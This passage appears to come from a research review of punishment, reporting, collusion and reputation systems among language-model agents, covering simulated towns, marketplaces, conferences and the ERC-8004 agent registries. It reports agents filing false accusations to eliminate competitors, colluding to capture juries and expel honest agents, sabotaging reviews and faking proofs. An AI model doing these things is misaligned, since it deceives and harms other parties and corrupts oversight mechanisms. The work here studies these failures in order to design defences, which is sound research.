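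Anchor probably wasn't weighing gains against losses, though. In some Study 2 runs, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, which removed much of the gain from offending. Offences fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, consistent with the instructions in its profile.

#### Who reports, and what happens to them

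The town's software imposed the fines, so agents did not have to pay to punish one another. They did have to report offences, and they left most of them unreported. When reporting required a trip to the police station, agents made 54 reports for 527 offences. When they could report from anywhere, they made 89 for 272. The increase suggests that many agents had been avoiding the trip, which is second-order free riding. But they still left most offences unreported, so some may have overlooked them or preferred to use their turn for something else.

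Across the two studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues count 93 offences against agents that had reported an offence, and describe them as retribution. These may not all have been revenge, because Anchor also attacked agents that had reported nobody. In Study 3, 12% of all offences were against reporters, which is close to the 11% chance that an offender choosing at random among nine others would pick any particular one. One run in Study 2, with 25 offences against reporters, looks more like deliberate revenge.

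### A host that judges its own agents

In the first three studies, one honest piece of software checked every action and judged every report. Study 4 instead divided the ten agents among three organisations. In half of the 20 runs, Organisation C, whose agents included Anchor, hosted the platform, so it blocked offences, kept the only log and judged reports. When C was honest, no offences occurred.

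The researchers then programmed C to let its own agents' offences through and delete them from the log. C also filed a false report every four hours against an innocent agent from another organisation. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 offences, and C rejected all 42 complaints about its own agents. C upheld all 55 of its own false reports and fined an innocent agent each time.

In the other runs, each organisation checked the shared record for itself. An action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and the accuser's organisation could not convict anyone on its own. When C tried the same cheats, no offences occurred and none of its 55 false reports succeeded.

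Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes followed from the design. The cheating was also scripted rather than chosen by a model. Only one of the three organisations cheated, so the study doesn't show what would happen if two colluded.

The agents' reactions, by contrast, were open. The other organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected them to stop complaining when complaints achieved nothing, or else to strike back. They attempted no more offences against C's agents than they had when the host was honest, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents, although the rules allowed it. A marketplace with a corrupt judge may therefore keep its users for some time, at least if their agents behave like these.

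### Deterring an offender and removing it

Losing points doesn't change the language model that runs an agent. A fine can therefore deter the agent only if the agent's prompt or memory mentions the fine and its instructions give it a reason to avoid another.

Either condition can fail. Teo's agents seem to have had no record of their punishments, and an operator could create the same situation by clearing its agent's memory after every job. Anchor knew about the reports against it, but its profile gave it a reason to seek conflict. With different instructions, an agent may respond to a single punishment, as the reluctant cooperators did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a 2025 study, *Law in Silico*, in which simulated agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. So the failure to deter Anchor doesn't show that fines never work on language models.

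An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from past games. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play simpler games, most of which rewarded cheating, before some of their games with punishment. Another model then wrote lessons from the simpler games, and the researchers added these lessons to the agents' prompts. Agents with these lessons earned 154 tokens on average. Agents that played the same games but received only bland advice earned 251, and those with no earlier games earned 212. In 62% of the reasoning that the researchers classified, agents with the lessons expected others to betray them. An agent that reads a log full of fines might similarly conclude that everybody cheats.

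Training could make a penalty's effect last. Lin and colleagues' agent, for example, adjusts its decision rule to raise its total reward, so it could learn to avoid actions that bring penalties. But an operator that rents its model from another company may not be able to retrain it after each fine. The operator can still rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model, so a fine may deter better if the operator has to pay it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents.

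Removing an offender protects others even if the offender learns nothing. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 offences in Study 3. Expelling it from the town after the first proven report in each run would have prevented most of its offences. The researchers only fined it, so nobody knows whether another agent would have taken its place. In a market, expelling a lying seller's agent would protect later buyers, provided that the operator couldn't bring it back under another name.

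Expulsion also does more harm than a fine when the judge is wrong. In each run, the cheating host filed 11 false reports against agents of the other two organisations, which had six agents between them. If every conviction had meant expulsion, the host could have removed all six by hour 24 of the 48-hour run.

Blocking harmful actions in advance avoids having to identify and punish offenders afterwards. In the 18 runs where the CoordX rules forbade all four offences, they blocked all 341 attempts. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, also found prevention more effective. In their experiment, 18 agents bartered goods, and any agent could take a partner's goods without handing over its own. A mediator that carried out both sides of a trade together worked better than a court that heard complaints or a system in which agents could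 pay to punish cheats.

Lies are harder for a platform to refuse, because it must first know that a statement is false. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that their rules can check which action an agent is taking, but not whether a permitted message misleads its readers. In the running example, the marketplace could refuse any claim that a component has been tested unless the seller attaches a signed test result. But the signature shows only who wrote the result, and that party may have lied.

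## Experiments with false accusations and collusion among language-model agents

In the simulated town, most accusations backed by the signed record were accurate, but a false accusation could never have succeeded. Marketplaces seldom have such complete evidence. If a marketplace relies on agents' word, a seller may be able to remove a competitor by falsely accusing it, and a group of sellers may be able to act as accuser, witnesses and jury.

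### When one report removes a competitor

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what agents do when a single report is enough to remove another agent. They built three simulated environments and ran each for up to 15 rounds.

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertised products. Each round, 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts, and an agent's reward was its number of votes.
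- In the chatbot environment, agents competed in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents each took up to 100 fish a round from a lake that started with 3,000 and partly refilled.

The agents were told to follow rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising, and to report anyone who broke them. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

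Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. To make the main group of bad agents, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned (further trained) a Qwen3 model on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code. These examples were unrelated to the three environments or to reporting. The good agents were the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. In other runs, Ye and Steinhardt used prompts instead of fine-tuning to make agents bad. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs, a second hinted that they could eliminate competitors, and the most explicit told them to invent justifications for reporting competitors.

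The fine-tuned bad marketers and chatbots filed many false reports, and the good agents disappeared almost as fast as the bad ones. Earlier research had found that this kind of training makes models misbehave on unrelated tasks, and here it also led them to misuse the reporting system meant to control misbehaviour. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training. Bad marketers trained on 20,000 examples filed more false reports than those trained on 10,000.

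In early trials, the agents rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added an instruction for every agent to consider its leaderboard position and whether its last opponent deserved reporting. Mentioning the two together may have suggested that reporting was a way to climb the leaderboard. But good agents received the same instruction and made few false reports, so it can't fully explain the bad agents' behavior.

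These results measure whether reports were accurate, not whether they were honest. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had broken the rules, and a report counted as false if it named an agent that this judge had not flagged. Honest mistakes therefore count as false reports, and some correct reports do too, because GPT-5 mini missed 20–24% of the offenders that a stronger judge found. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of dishonesty. One bad marketer wrote that it would report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition", and only bad agents gave such reasons.

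### Why the fishers' accusations were mostly true

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt argue that this is because a marketer benefits from removing any competitor, while a fisher benefits most from removing one that overfishes.

If 16 marketers share 64 votes, they average 4 each, and that rises to about 4.3 when any one of them leaves, honest or not. In the fishery, the growth formula limits the stock's recovery to 225 fish a round. An agent that takes the maximum of 100 uses nearly half of that, so removing it protects the others' future catches far more than removing an agent that takes 10.

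This explains why offenders made the best targets, but not why the bad agents left the others alone. Agents gave up nothing by reporting, and removing a fisher with a modest catch would also have left a few more fish. Other differences between the environments probably contributed. Fishers could see everyone's catch, while marketers saw only the most popular posts. The stronger judge also found violations by 70% of fishers, compared with 62% of chatbots and 38% of marketers, so even random accusations would have been right more often in the fishery.

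When Ye and Steinhardt instead used the win-at-all-costs prompt, the bad fishers accused others indiscriminately. Within three rounds, their reports had eliminated most of the population.

The fine-tuned fishers' accurate reports are weak evidence of honesty, like truthful self-reports from agents that had nothing to hide.

### Checking reports and weighing the reporter

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms, the simplest of which removes every reported agent. The next simplest, Checked, uses a very small language model to review each report. The model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the system removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. Checked doesn't penalize false reporters, so they can accuse the same agent again in the next round.

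Backfire works the same way but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report. But this also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or are right when the model is wrong.

The remaining two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each reporter a reliability score. In RepVote, the score is

(2 + confirmed reports) / (3 + confirmed reports + rejected reports).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the accused, and the small model checks the accused only when this total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record must report several times, or other agents must also report the accused. After each check, the total returns to zero and the reporters' scores change.

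An agent can exploit RepVote by filing two true reports for every false one, which keeps its score at 2/3 forever. EscRepVote prevents this by making each rejected report count for more than the one before. The first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, so three rejected reports add 18 to the denominator of the agent's score instead of the 3 they would add under RepVote.

Suppose a seller's agent accuses an honest competitor once every round, and each check clears the competitor. The table shows how the accuser's influence falls if each accusation counts as one rejected report.

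| Rejected reports so far | RepVote score | Reports needed for next check | EscRepVote score | Reports needed for next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

Over 15 rounds, the accuser can force 15 checks under Checked, 6 under RepVote and 4 under EscRepVote. Fewer checks make the competitor safer because the model sometimes confirms a false report. If it does so 5% of the time, independently for each check, the competitor's chance of removal is 54% after 15 checks, 26% after 6 and 19% after 4.

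#### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it removed offenders while sparing agents that followed the rules. Random removal scores 1, and higher scores are better. The table covers the bad agents that were fine-tuned and those given the most explicit prompt.

| Mechanism | Fine-tuned: marketing | Fine-tuned: chatbots | Fine-tuned: fishery | Explicit prompt: marketing | Explicit prompt: chatbots | Explicit prompt: fishery |
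|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents with the explicit prompt, because they filed so many false reports that Backfire could remove them for those reports alone. But it did worse than random removal against the fine-tuned chatbots, so it is risky for a marketplace whose operators don't know what kind of dishonest agents they will face.

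EscRepVote was the most dependable. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and in 8 of them it used less checking than Checked. Ye and Steinhardt's best mechanism wrongly removed about half as many agents as removing an agent after any report did, at the same rate of correct removals.

#### What the reliability score does not do

EscRepVote did better because it gave less weight to unreliable reporters, not because it deterred them. Agents could see which agents had been removed, but not whose reports had failed or what their own reliability scores were, so they had almost no way to learn that false reports reduced their influence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reliability score makes agents more honest.

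Sellers that knew their scores might lie less or choose their lies more carefully. An agent could build up its score with true reports and rely on it later when filing a few false ones, as an enemy does in Sobel's theory of credibility. In Ye and Steinhardt's analysis, an agent that files 300 reports and wants each to be enough to trigger a check can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote.

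The escalating penalty has a drawback that 15 rounds are too few to reveal. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if any fixed fraction of an agent's reports is false, even through honest mistakes, its EscRepVote score eventually falls to zero. An honest agent whose reports are wrong 5% of the time falls below 2/3 after about 120 reports, and after 1,000 its score is 0.20, compared with 0.95 under RepVote. Reports from the marketplace's most active honest agents would gradually lose their influence. Letting old mistakes expire could help, but it would also benefit dishonest agents.

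### When colluders sit on the jury

A few of the bad marketers in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments sent private messages asking others to report a third agent. Under Checked or the reputation mechanisms, extra reports can only trigger a check, and the small model still determines the verdict. Colluders have more power where agents judge one another, because they can vote on the verdict.

Suppose a marketplace draws five agents at random for each jury and decides by majority. If colluders make up a share p of a large population, the chance that they hold at least three seats is

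10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table compares this with a larger jury and with a rule that requires four of five votes to convict.

| Colluders' share of the population | Control a jury of 5 | Control a jury of 15 | Can convict if 4 of 5 votes are needed | Can block conviction if 4 of 5 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 35% | 24% | 11% | 5% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 81% |

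A larger jury helps a lot when colluders are a small minority, but not once they reach half. Requiring four votes for a conviction protects innocent agents but makes it much easier for colluders to protect each other, since two of them can then block one.

Even the 6% chance in the first row is too high if colluders can keep making accusations. If they accuse the same agent ten times, each time before a new jury, they have a 45% chance of controlling at least one of the juries. A marketplace that uses juries therefore also needs something like the reliability score, so that agents lose influence when their accusations fail.

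The calculation assumes that everyone outside the coalition votes honestly and independently. Copies of one model may violate both assumptions. *More than Independent* (2026) found that average collusion across five models rose from 17% in groups of 2 copies to 56% in groups of 128.

#### Juries in a society of mathematicians

Google DeepMind tested juries of agents in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on December 4, 2026. The results below come from a news report, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). The system had 100 agents, most running on Gemini 4 models. They worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs, and added their proofs to a shared library. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

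Without governance, 44–50% of proofs were fraudulent. With governance, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without sanctioning any honest agent. A fraudulent proof is a false claim about one's own work, so this experiment comes closer to testing truthfulness than most experiments with sanctions do. It also looks like a success against second-order free riding, since the agents policed one another without being specifically told to.

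The system's weakness was collusion. A dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the peer juries and use them to expel honest agents, as expected from the jury calculation. Each expulsion also makes later juries easier to control. If 50 of 100 agents collude and expel 10 honest ones, the colluders make up 56% of the remaining agents, and their chance of controlling a five-member jury rises from 50% to 60%.

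Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted takeover better than peer juries did. EconoTimes doesn't report how much better, so it is unclear how safe either alternative was. These juries probably did better because a coalition can't gain seats on them just by having more members in the population.

A coalition could expel honest mathematicians even when software can check their proofs, because a check only provides evidence, and jurors who have agreed on the verdict in advance can ignore it.

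### Rings that trade good reviews

Colluders can also gain by praising one another, even when they make up far less than half the population. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, studied this kind of collusion in simulated AI research conferences, where agents both submit papers and review those of others, so reviewers compete with the agents they judge.

In the simulation, four reviewers score each paper, and the conference accepts the best 27%. A colluding reviewer gives an ally's paper the top score, and a saboteur scores a competitor's paper two levels below its honest opinion. The simulation records each reviewer's honest opinion, so it can directly measure whether a review is honest.

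#### Who chooses the reviewers

Li and colleagues prove that a ring's influence under random assignment depends on a single number, the average number of allies among a paper's reviewers. If a paper has R reviewers and its author has m allies among the A − 1 other agents, this number is

E = Rm / (A − 1),

and the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is never more than E.

In a ring of 20 authors, each has 19 allies. With four reviewers per paper and 100 agents in total, 58% of the ring's papers have at least one ally as a reviewer. With 10,000 agents, about 0.8% do, and the ring got only 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion.

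Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, which removes this protection. If the conference grants each of m allies' bids with probability π, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at least 1 − (1 − π)ᵐ, however large the conference is. For the ring of 20, granting 10% of bids gives a chance of at least 86%. In the simulation with 10,000 agents, collusion got 43% of the ring's papers accepted when the conference granted 10% of bids, and 71% when it granted 30%.

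The same reasoning applies to a marketplace for software components. If the marketplace randomly assigns agents to test and rate each component, small rings lose influence as the market grows. But if agents choose whom to rate, ring members can always rate each other, as rings that trade ratings do in real markets.

To keep an ally from reviewing more than 10% of the ring's papers, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of ring members' bids. Dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores helped only partly, removing 31% of the ring's advantage in groups of 50.

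#### Why ring members also attack outsiders

When a saboteur pushes a good paper off the accepted list, another paper takes its place, but the saboteur can't choose which. If 100 rejected papers are equally likely to take the free place and the saboteur wrote two of them, it gains 0.02 acceptances on average. If it belongs to a ring of five agents who each wrote two of the 100, the ring gains 0.10 on average, and the saboteur's risk of getting caught is the same. So a saboteur that cares about the whole ring has a stronger reason to damage outsiders.

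A rating that controls future access has a similar effect. In simulated conferences, purely calculating agents sabotaged 10% of the time when every agent could submit the same number of papers, and 61% of the time when agents with higher past scores could submit more. In general, as a bad rating becomes more harmful to an agent, its competitors can gain more by giving it one unfairly.

Li and colleagues also ran 90 conferences with language-model agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Each conference had 50 agents, including two rings of five. The instructions listed sabotage and collusion as options, so agents didn't have to think of them.

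| Share of opportunities in which reviewers sabotaged a competitor | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, told to maximise the ring's acceptances | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek, told to count only their own papers | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen, told to maximise the ring's acceptances | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen, told to count only their own papers | 26% | 15% |

The figures come from conferences with the equal submission limit. Making the limit depend on scores changed the language models' behaviour far less than the calculating agents'. DeepSeek reviewers outside the rings sabotaged 20% of the time, up from 12%, and the Qwen reviewers showed no increase.

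Ring members attacked outsiders more than self-interest explains. Even when told to count only their own papers, they sabotaged much more than other reviewers did, whereas calculating agents with the same goal showed no such difference. Li and colleagues link this to earlier findings that language models favour their own group. Rewarding agents only for their own results might therefore reduce this dishonesty without ending it.

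### How reputation holds a ring together

Members of a collusion ring, like traders in an honest market, can be tempted to cheat each other. Each would like the others to praise its products without taking the risk of praising theirs. Reputation can solve this problem too, if members track who returns the praise and stop helping those who don't.

The condition for cooperation in the donation game also applies to collusion. Suppose a false review brings its writer an expected penalty of 1 and the agent it praises a benefit of 5. If members of a collusion ring alternate between giving and receiving praise, and expel anyone who refuses, the ring can last whenever they value the next round at least 1/5 as much as the present one. Boyd and Richerson's warning that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour therefore covers collusion.

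In Li and colleagues' rings with fixed membership, DeepSeek members boosted their allies' papers in 88–100% of opportunities and Qwen members in 83–100%. This is not evidence that reputation kept them loyal, because they could not choose or drop their allies. In other runs, DeepSeek agents could do both, and they kept their agreements somewhat less often, 69–93% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' two colluding gossipers were loyal because the researchers had programmed them to be.

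A colluding ring that relies on reputation has to know whether its members kept their promises. Public, signed reviews make this easy, so they help a ring discipline its members as well as helping buyers trace liars. If the marketplace knows who wrote each review but hides the names from other agents, a member can accept praise and secretly give an honest review in return. Hiding names works less well when a product has only one review, since the ring can guess who wrote it.

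The marketplace could also pay members to expose their ring. Suppose the numbers are the same and each member gives and receives one review per round. Membership is then worth 4 a round, and future membership is worth 76 if δ is 0.95. The reward would have to exceed 76, and a reward that large would also tempt agents to accuse innocent groups.

Collusion rings of AI agents might grow larger than human ones, since an agent with a database could presumably keep track of thousands of allies. Li and colleagues simulated agents that formed their own alliances, with limits on the number of allies based on how many relationships people can maintain. In groups of 100, a limit of 5 allies reduced the total quality of accepted papers by 0.6%. Without any limit, agents allied with half of the group, and quality fell by 35%. An automatic detector flagged about 324 pairs per run for repeatedly boosting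 each other, but this did not restore the lost quality.

### What each defence relies on

Checking reports works only if the checker is competent and honest. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the checker's language model directly, but they didn't test this. A seller might, for example, word an advertisement so that the model misses a false claim. The party that runs the checker can also cheat, like the host that Hyland-Wood and colleagues programmed to uphold its own false reports. A reliability score would make this worse, because the cheating host's accusers would gain a point for every false report it confirmed.

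Random juries depend on an honest draw and on colluders remaining a minority. Colluders can easily become a majority if operators can add agents at will. An operator with 20 colluding agents in a marketplace with 80 honest ones could make up half the population by adding 60 more. Even a large random jury then offers little protection, so the marketplace would have to limit how many agents each operator can enter or draw jurors by operator rather than by agent.

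Police agents and outside juries avoid this problem, but somebody has to appoint them. One option is to appoint agents with good records. The AI conference ICLR will similarly count only authors with papers accepted at major venues as qualified reviewers in 2027. In Li and colleagues' simulation of this kind of rule, agents that qualified at the start and those that didn't had nearly equal success when all reviews were honest. When sabotage was possible, the initially qualified agents averaged 0.316 acceptances a round and the others 0.287. Established sellers appointed as judges could likewise use their power to hold back newcomers.

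Evidence that anyone can check limits a judge's discretion only if the judge has to follow it. In the running example, the marketplace could rerun the component's public test and automatically clear the seller if it passes. If it fails, a jury would decide only whether the seller lied or made an honest mistake. Colluders who controlled the jury could still get an honest mistake ruled a lie, but they couldn't convict a seller whose component passes the test.

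## Evidence from rating systems in use, for people and for AI agents

People have relied on online ratings to trade with strangers since the 1990s, so the longest record comes from human markets. The rating systems for AI agents described here went live only in 2026.

### What a good record earns on eBay

Sellers with many good ratings on the auction site eBay may also offer better goods and write clearer descriptions, so their higher prices don't show what the ratings themselves are worth. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, isolated the effect of reputation by having an established dealer in vintage postcards sell matched pairs of lots, one under his usual identity and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual identity, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

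This experiment measured the prices buyers paid, not sellers' honesty. The same man sold every lot, both as the established dealer and as the "newcomers", so the newcomers were as honest as the dealer, but buyers still paid them less.

The honesty condition gives a rough idea of how much lying such a premium could deter. Suppose a dealer sells one lot per period and weights each period at 0.95 of the one before. If he can start again as a newcomer after losing his reputation, he loses only the premium. His future premiums are worth 0.95 × 8.1% / 0.05, or 154% of the price of one lot. If he takes a buyer's money and sends nothing, he gains up to 100% of the price, so the premium deters him if cheating carries at least a 65% chance of losing his reputation. But if a lot sells for twice the usual price, the premium may not deter him even if he is certain to lose his reputation.

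Buyers may also ignore the first few complaints. In a working paper of the same name, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) describe a second experiment that compared new seller identities with and without negative ratings. One or two negative ratings had no effect on price, even though these sellers had few positive ones.

### Why bad ratings go missing

When buyers and sellers rate each other, a buyer who complains may get a bad rating in return. Some buyers will therefore keep quiet, and the seller's record will look better than its conduct. Suppose a seller misleads 10 of its 100 buyers, and the other 90 leave good ratings. If all ten complain, 90% of its ratings are good. If eight of them keep quiet, 90 of 92 ratings are good, or about 98%. A seller that misled only two of its 100 buyers, both of whom complained, would have about the same score.

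Guided by patterns of feedback on eBay and other platforms, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) concluded in *Engineering Trust* that reciprocity distorts both which ratings people leave and what those ratings contain. When they changed how feedback flowed in laboratory experiments, reputations became more accurate, traders trusted one another more, and trade became more efficient. A platform can, for example, hide both ratings until each side has submitted one, so that neither can retaliate.

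This remedy might carry over to AI agents, because it removes the opportunity to retaliate and doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. An agent that only buys loses little from a bad rating, but one that also sells could lose business. If its operator tells it to protect its score, it has a reason to stay silent about a seller that lied. But hidden ratings don't stop a seller from retaliating later in some other way, and they do nothing about bought ratings.

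### Bought reviews

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, summarises their research on sellers who recruit reviewers for Amazon products in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews*, combined data from these groups with the products' Amazon ratings, sales ranks, prices and advertising. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews.

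A rise in sales after a seller buys reviews might be due to advertising done at the same time. To separate the two effects, the study used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy. It found that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales, which means that false reports redirect customers.

Fake reviews seem to be common. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work* estimates that as many as 4.5 million sellers obtained them through Facebook groups in one year. A team of students had infiltrated the groups, so the researchers could see exactly when sellers started and stopped asking for reviews. This is unusually direct evidence of dishonest reports. It doesn't show how many of those sellers also lied about their products, and a seller of good products may buy reviews because its competitors do.

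#### What removal figures leave out

Platforms publish figures on the fakes they catch. The review site Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. Users posted 61 million reviews that year, as SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* notes, so the site removed about 7 fake reviews for every 100 reviews posted.

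That ratio isn't the share of reviews that were fake, because the filters may have missed some. The same number of removals would leave another 500,000 fakes up if the filters caught 90% of them, or 4.5 million if they caught half. Automatic removals rose by 53% from 2023, which could mean better detection, more fakes or both. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google Maps users posted over 1 billion reviews in 2025. If only 1% of those were undetected fakes, there would be over 10 million of them.

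Some suspicious reviews stay up even after a platform has noticed a problem. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a business that had 4.9 stars from 974 reviews despite a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour. People who had never reviewed any other business left 91% of its five-star ratings. This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove the reviews were fake, because honest customers also write first reviews. Trustpilot told Which? that it had removed suspected fakes from the businesses in the investigation.

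### How the ERC-8004 registries work

The most developed public rating system for AI agents is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and storing feedback about them on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025 as an addition to the Agent2Agent protocol, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It has three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. A sale of a software component would go through them as follows.

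1. The seller registers its agent in the Identity Registry. The registry issues a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and network addresses. Whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry and can transfer it.
2. A buyer's agent looks up earlier feedback on that number in the Reputation Registry, then decides whether to buy. It pays through a separate system.
3. The buyer's agent posts feedback, which consists of a number, up to two tags naming what the number measures, and an optional link to a longer file. The file can include proof of payment. The buyer can revoke the feedback later, but this only marks the record and doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a response, such as evidence of a refund.
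4. The seller can ask for an independent check through the Validation Registry. It names a validator, which might rerun the component's tests, and only that validator can record the verdict.

Nobody checks the seller's description when the seller registers. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that it can't guarantee that agents have the abilities they advertise, and relies on feedback and validation to check them. But the seller chooses the validator, so a buyer can rely on the verdict only as far as they trust that validator. The standard leaves any penalties for careless or corrupt validators to others.

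#### Who may post feedback

In both drafts, a client could rate an agent only if the agent had authorised it to do so when accepting the client's job. This gave some protection against false accusations, since a competitor would have needed the agent's permission to rate it. But an agent could have refused permission to clients that seemed likely to complain, and authorised accomplices to praise it.

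The registry that went live dropped this requirement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators. An operator can easily get around even that restriction by opening a new wallet and rating the agent from there. The live registry also accepts almost any number as a score, while the later draft allowed only 0 to 100.

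### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
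| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers with suspicious shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical price of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Hardly any of the feedback includes evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. They found that 93.8% of reviewers there had sent no payment of the main kind that agents use. Some of these reviewers may have paid another way or used a free service, but readers can't tell from the registry.

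Even a perfect score can be uninformative about an agent. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a record from February that gives an agent 100 for "privacy". The reviewer's comment mentions neither the agent nor privacy: "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments."

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that one party might control by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's wallet and grouping wallets with a common source. This method may flag some independent reviewers, since two strangers can share a source if, for instance, both withdrew money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also behaved suspiciously, moving from agent to agent and reusing the same scores and tags, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

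Among agents that also had other feedback, the suspicious feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think automated programs posted much of the suspicious feedback to build up reputations in bulk.

#### Buying a better score

The registry doesn't calculate an official score. A reader chooses which reviewers to count, and the registry averages their ratings. If the reader counts everybody, an attacker can change the result very cheaply. With ratings limited to 0–100, raising an average from m to a target τ takes

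k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

extra ratings of 100, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more to reach 90. An agent with 200 such ratings needs 100 more, which would take only 27 cents on Base at the typical price. Without the limit, a single extreme number is enough. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

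Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or a trimmed average, so that one extreme rating can't dominate. This doesn't help much while ratings are cheap. An attacker needs about 200 false ratings to control the median of 200 honest ones, and 200 ratings cost 54 cents on Base. Their other proposals aim to raise that price, for example by requiring proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent, or a deposit that the reviewer loses if the feedback turns out to be false.

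The numbers often aren't comparable either. Reviewers have used the field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, sometimes with different scales under the same tag, so a "4" can be a good rating or a terrible one. Zhu and colleagues' agents did better when their scores had an agreed meaning, but the registry's users have to agree on one themselves.

#### What the measurements leave open

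Little money was at stake, as the median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in traceable payments. That is still 259 times the price of one false rating, but few people would bother to cheat for so little. The registries are therefore better evidence of how easily an open system fills with worthless feedback than of how agents behave when large orders depend on their ratings. Xiong and colleagues didn't examine whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

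It's also unclear how much of the feedback came from AI agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that ordinary wallets posted most of it and that registered agents rarely rated one another. Agents can also use ordinary wallets, so they may have posted more of the feedback than these findings suggest. No one has compared the ratings with what the agents did, so the honesty of the agents and their reviewers hasn't been measured.

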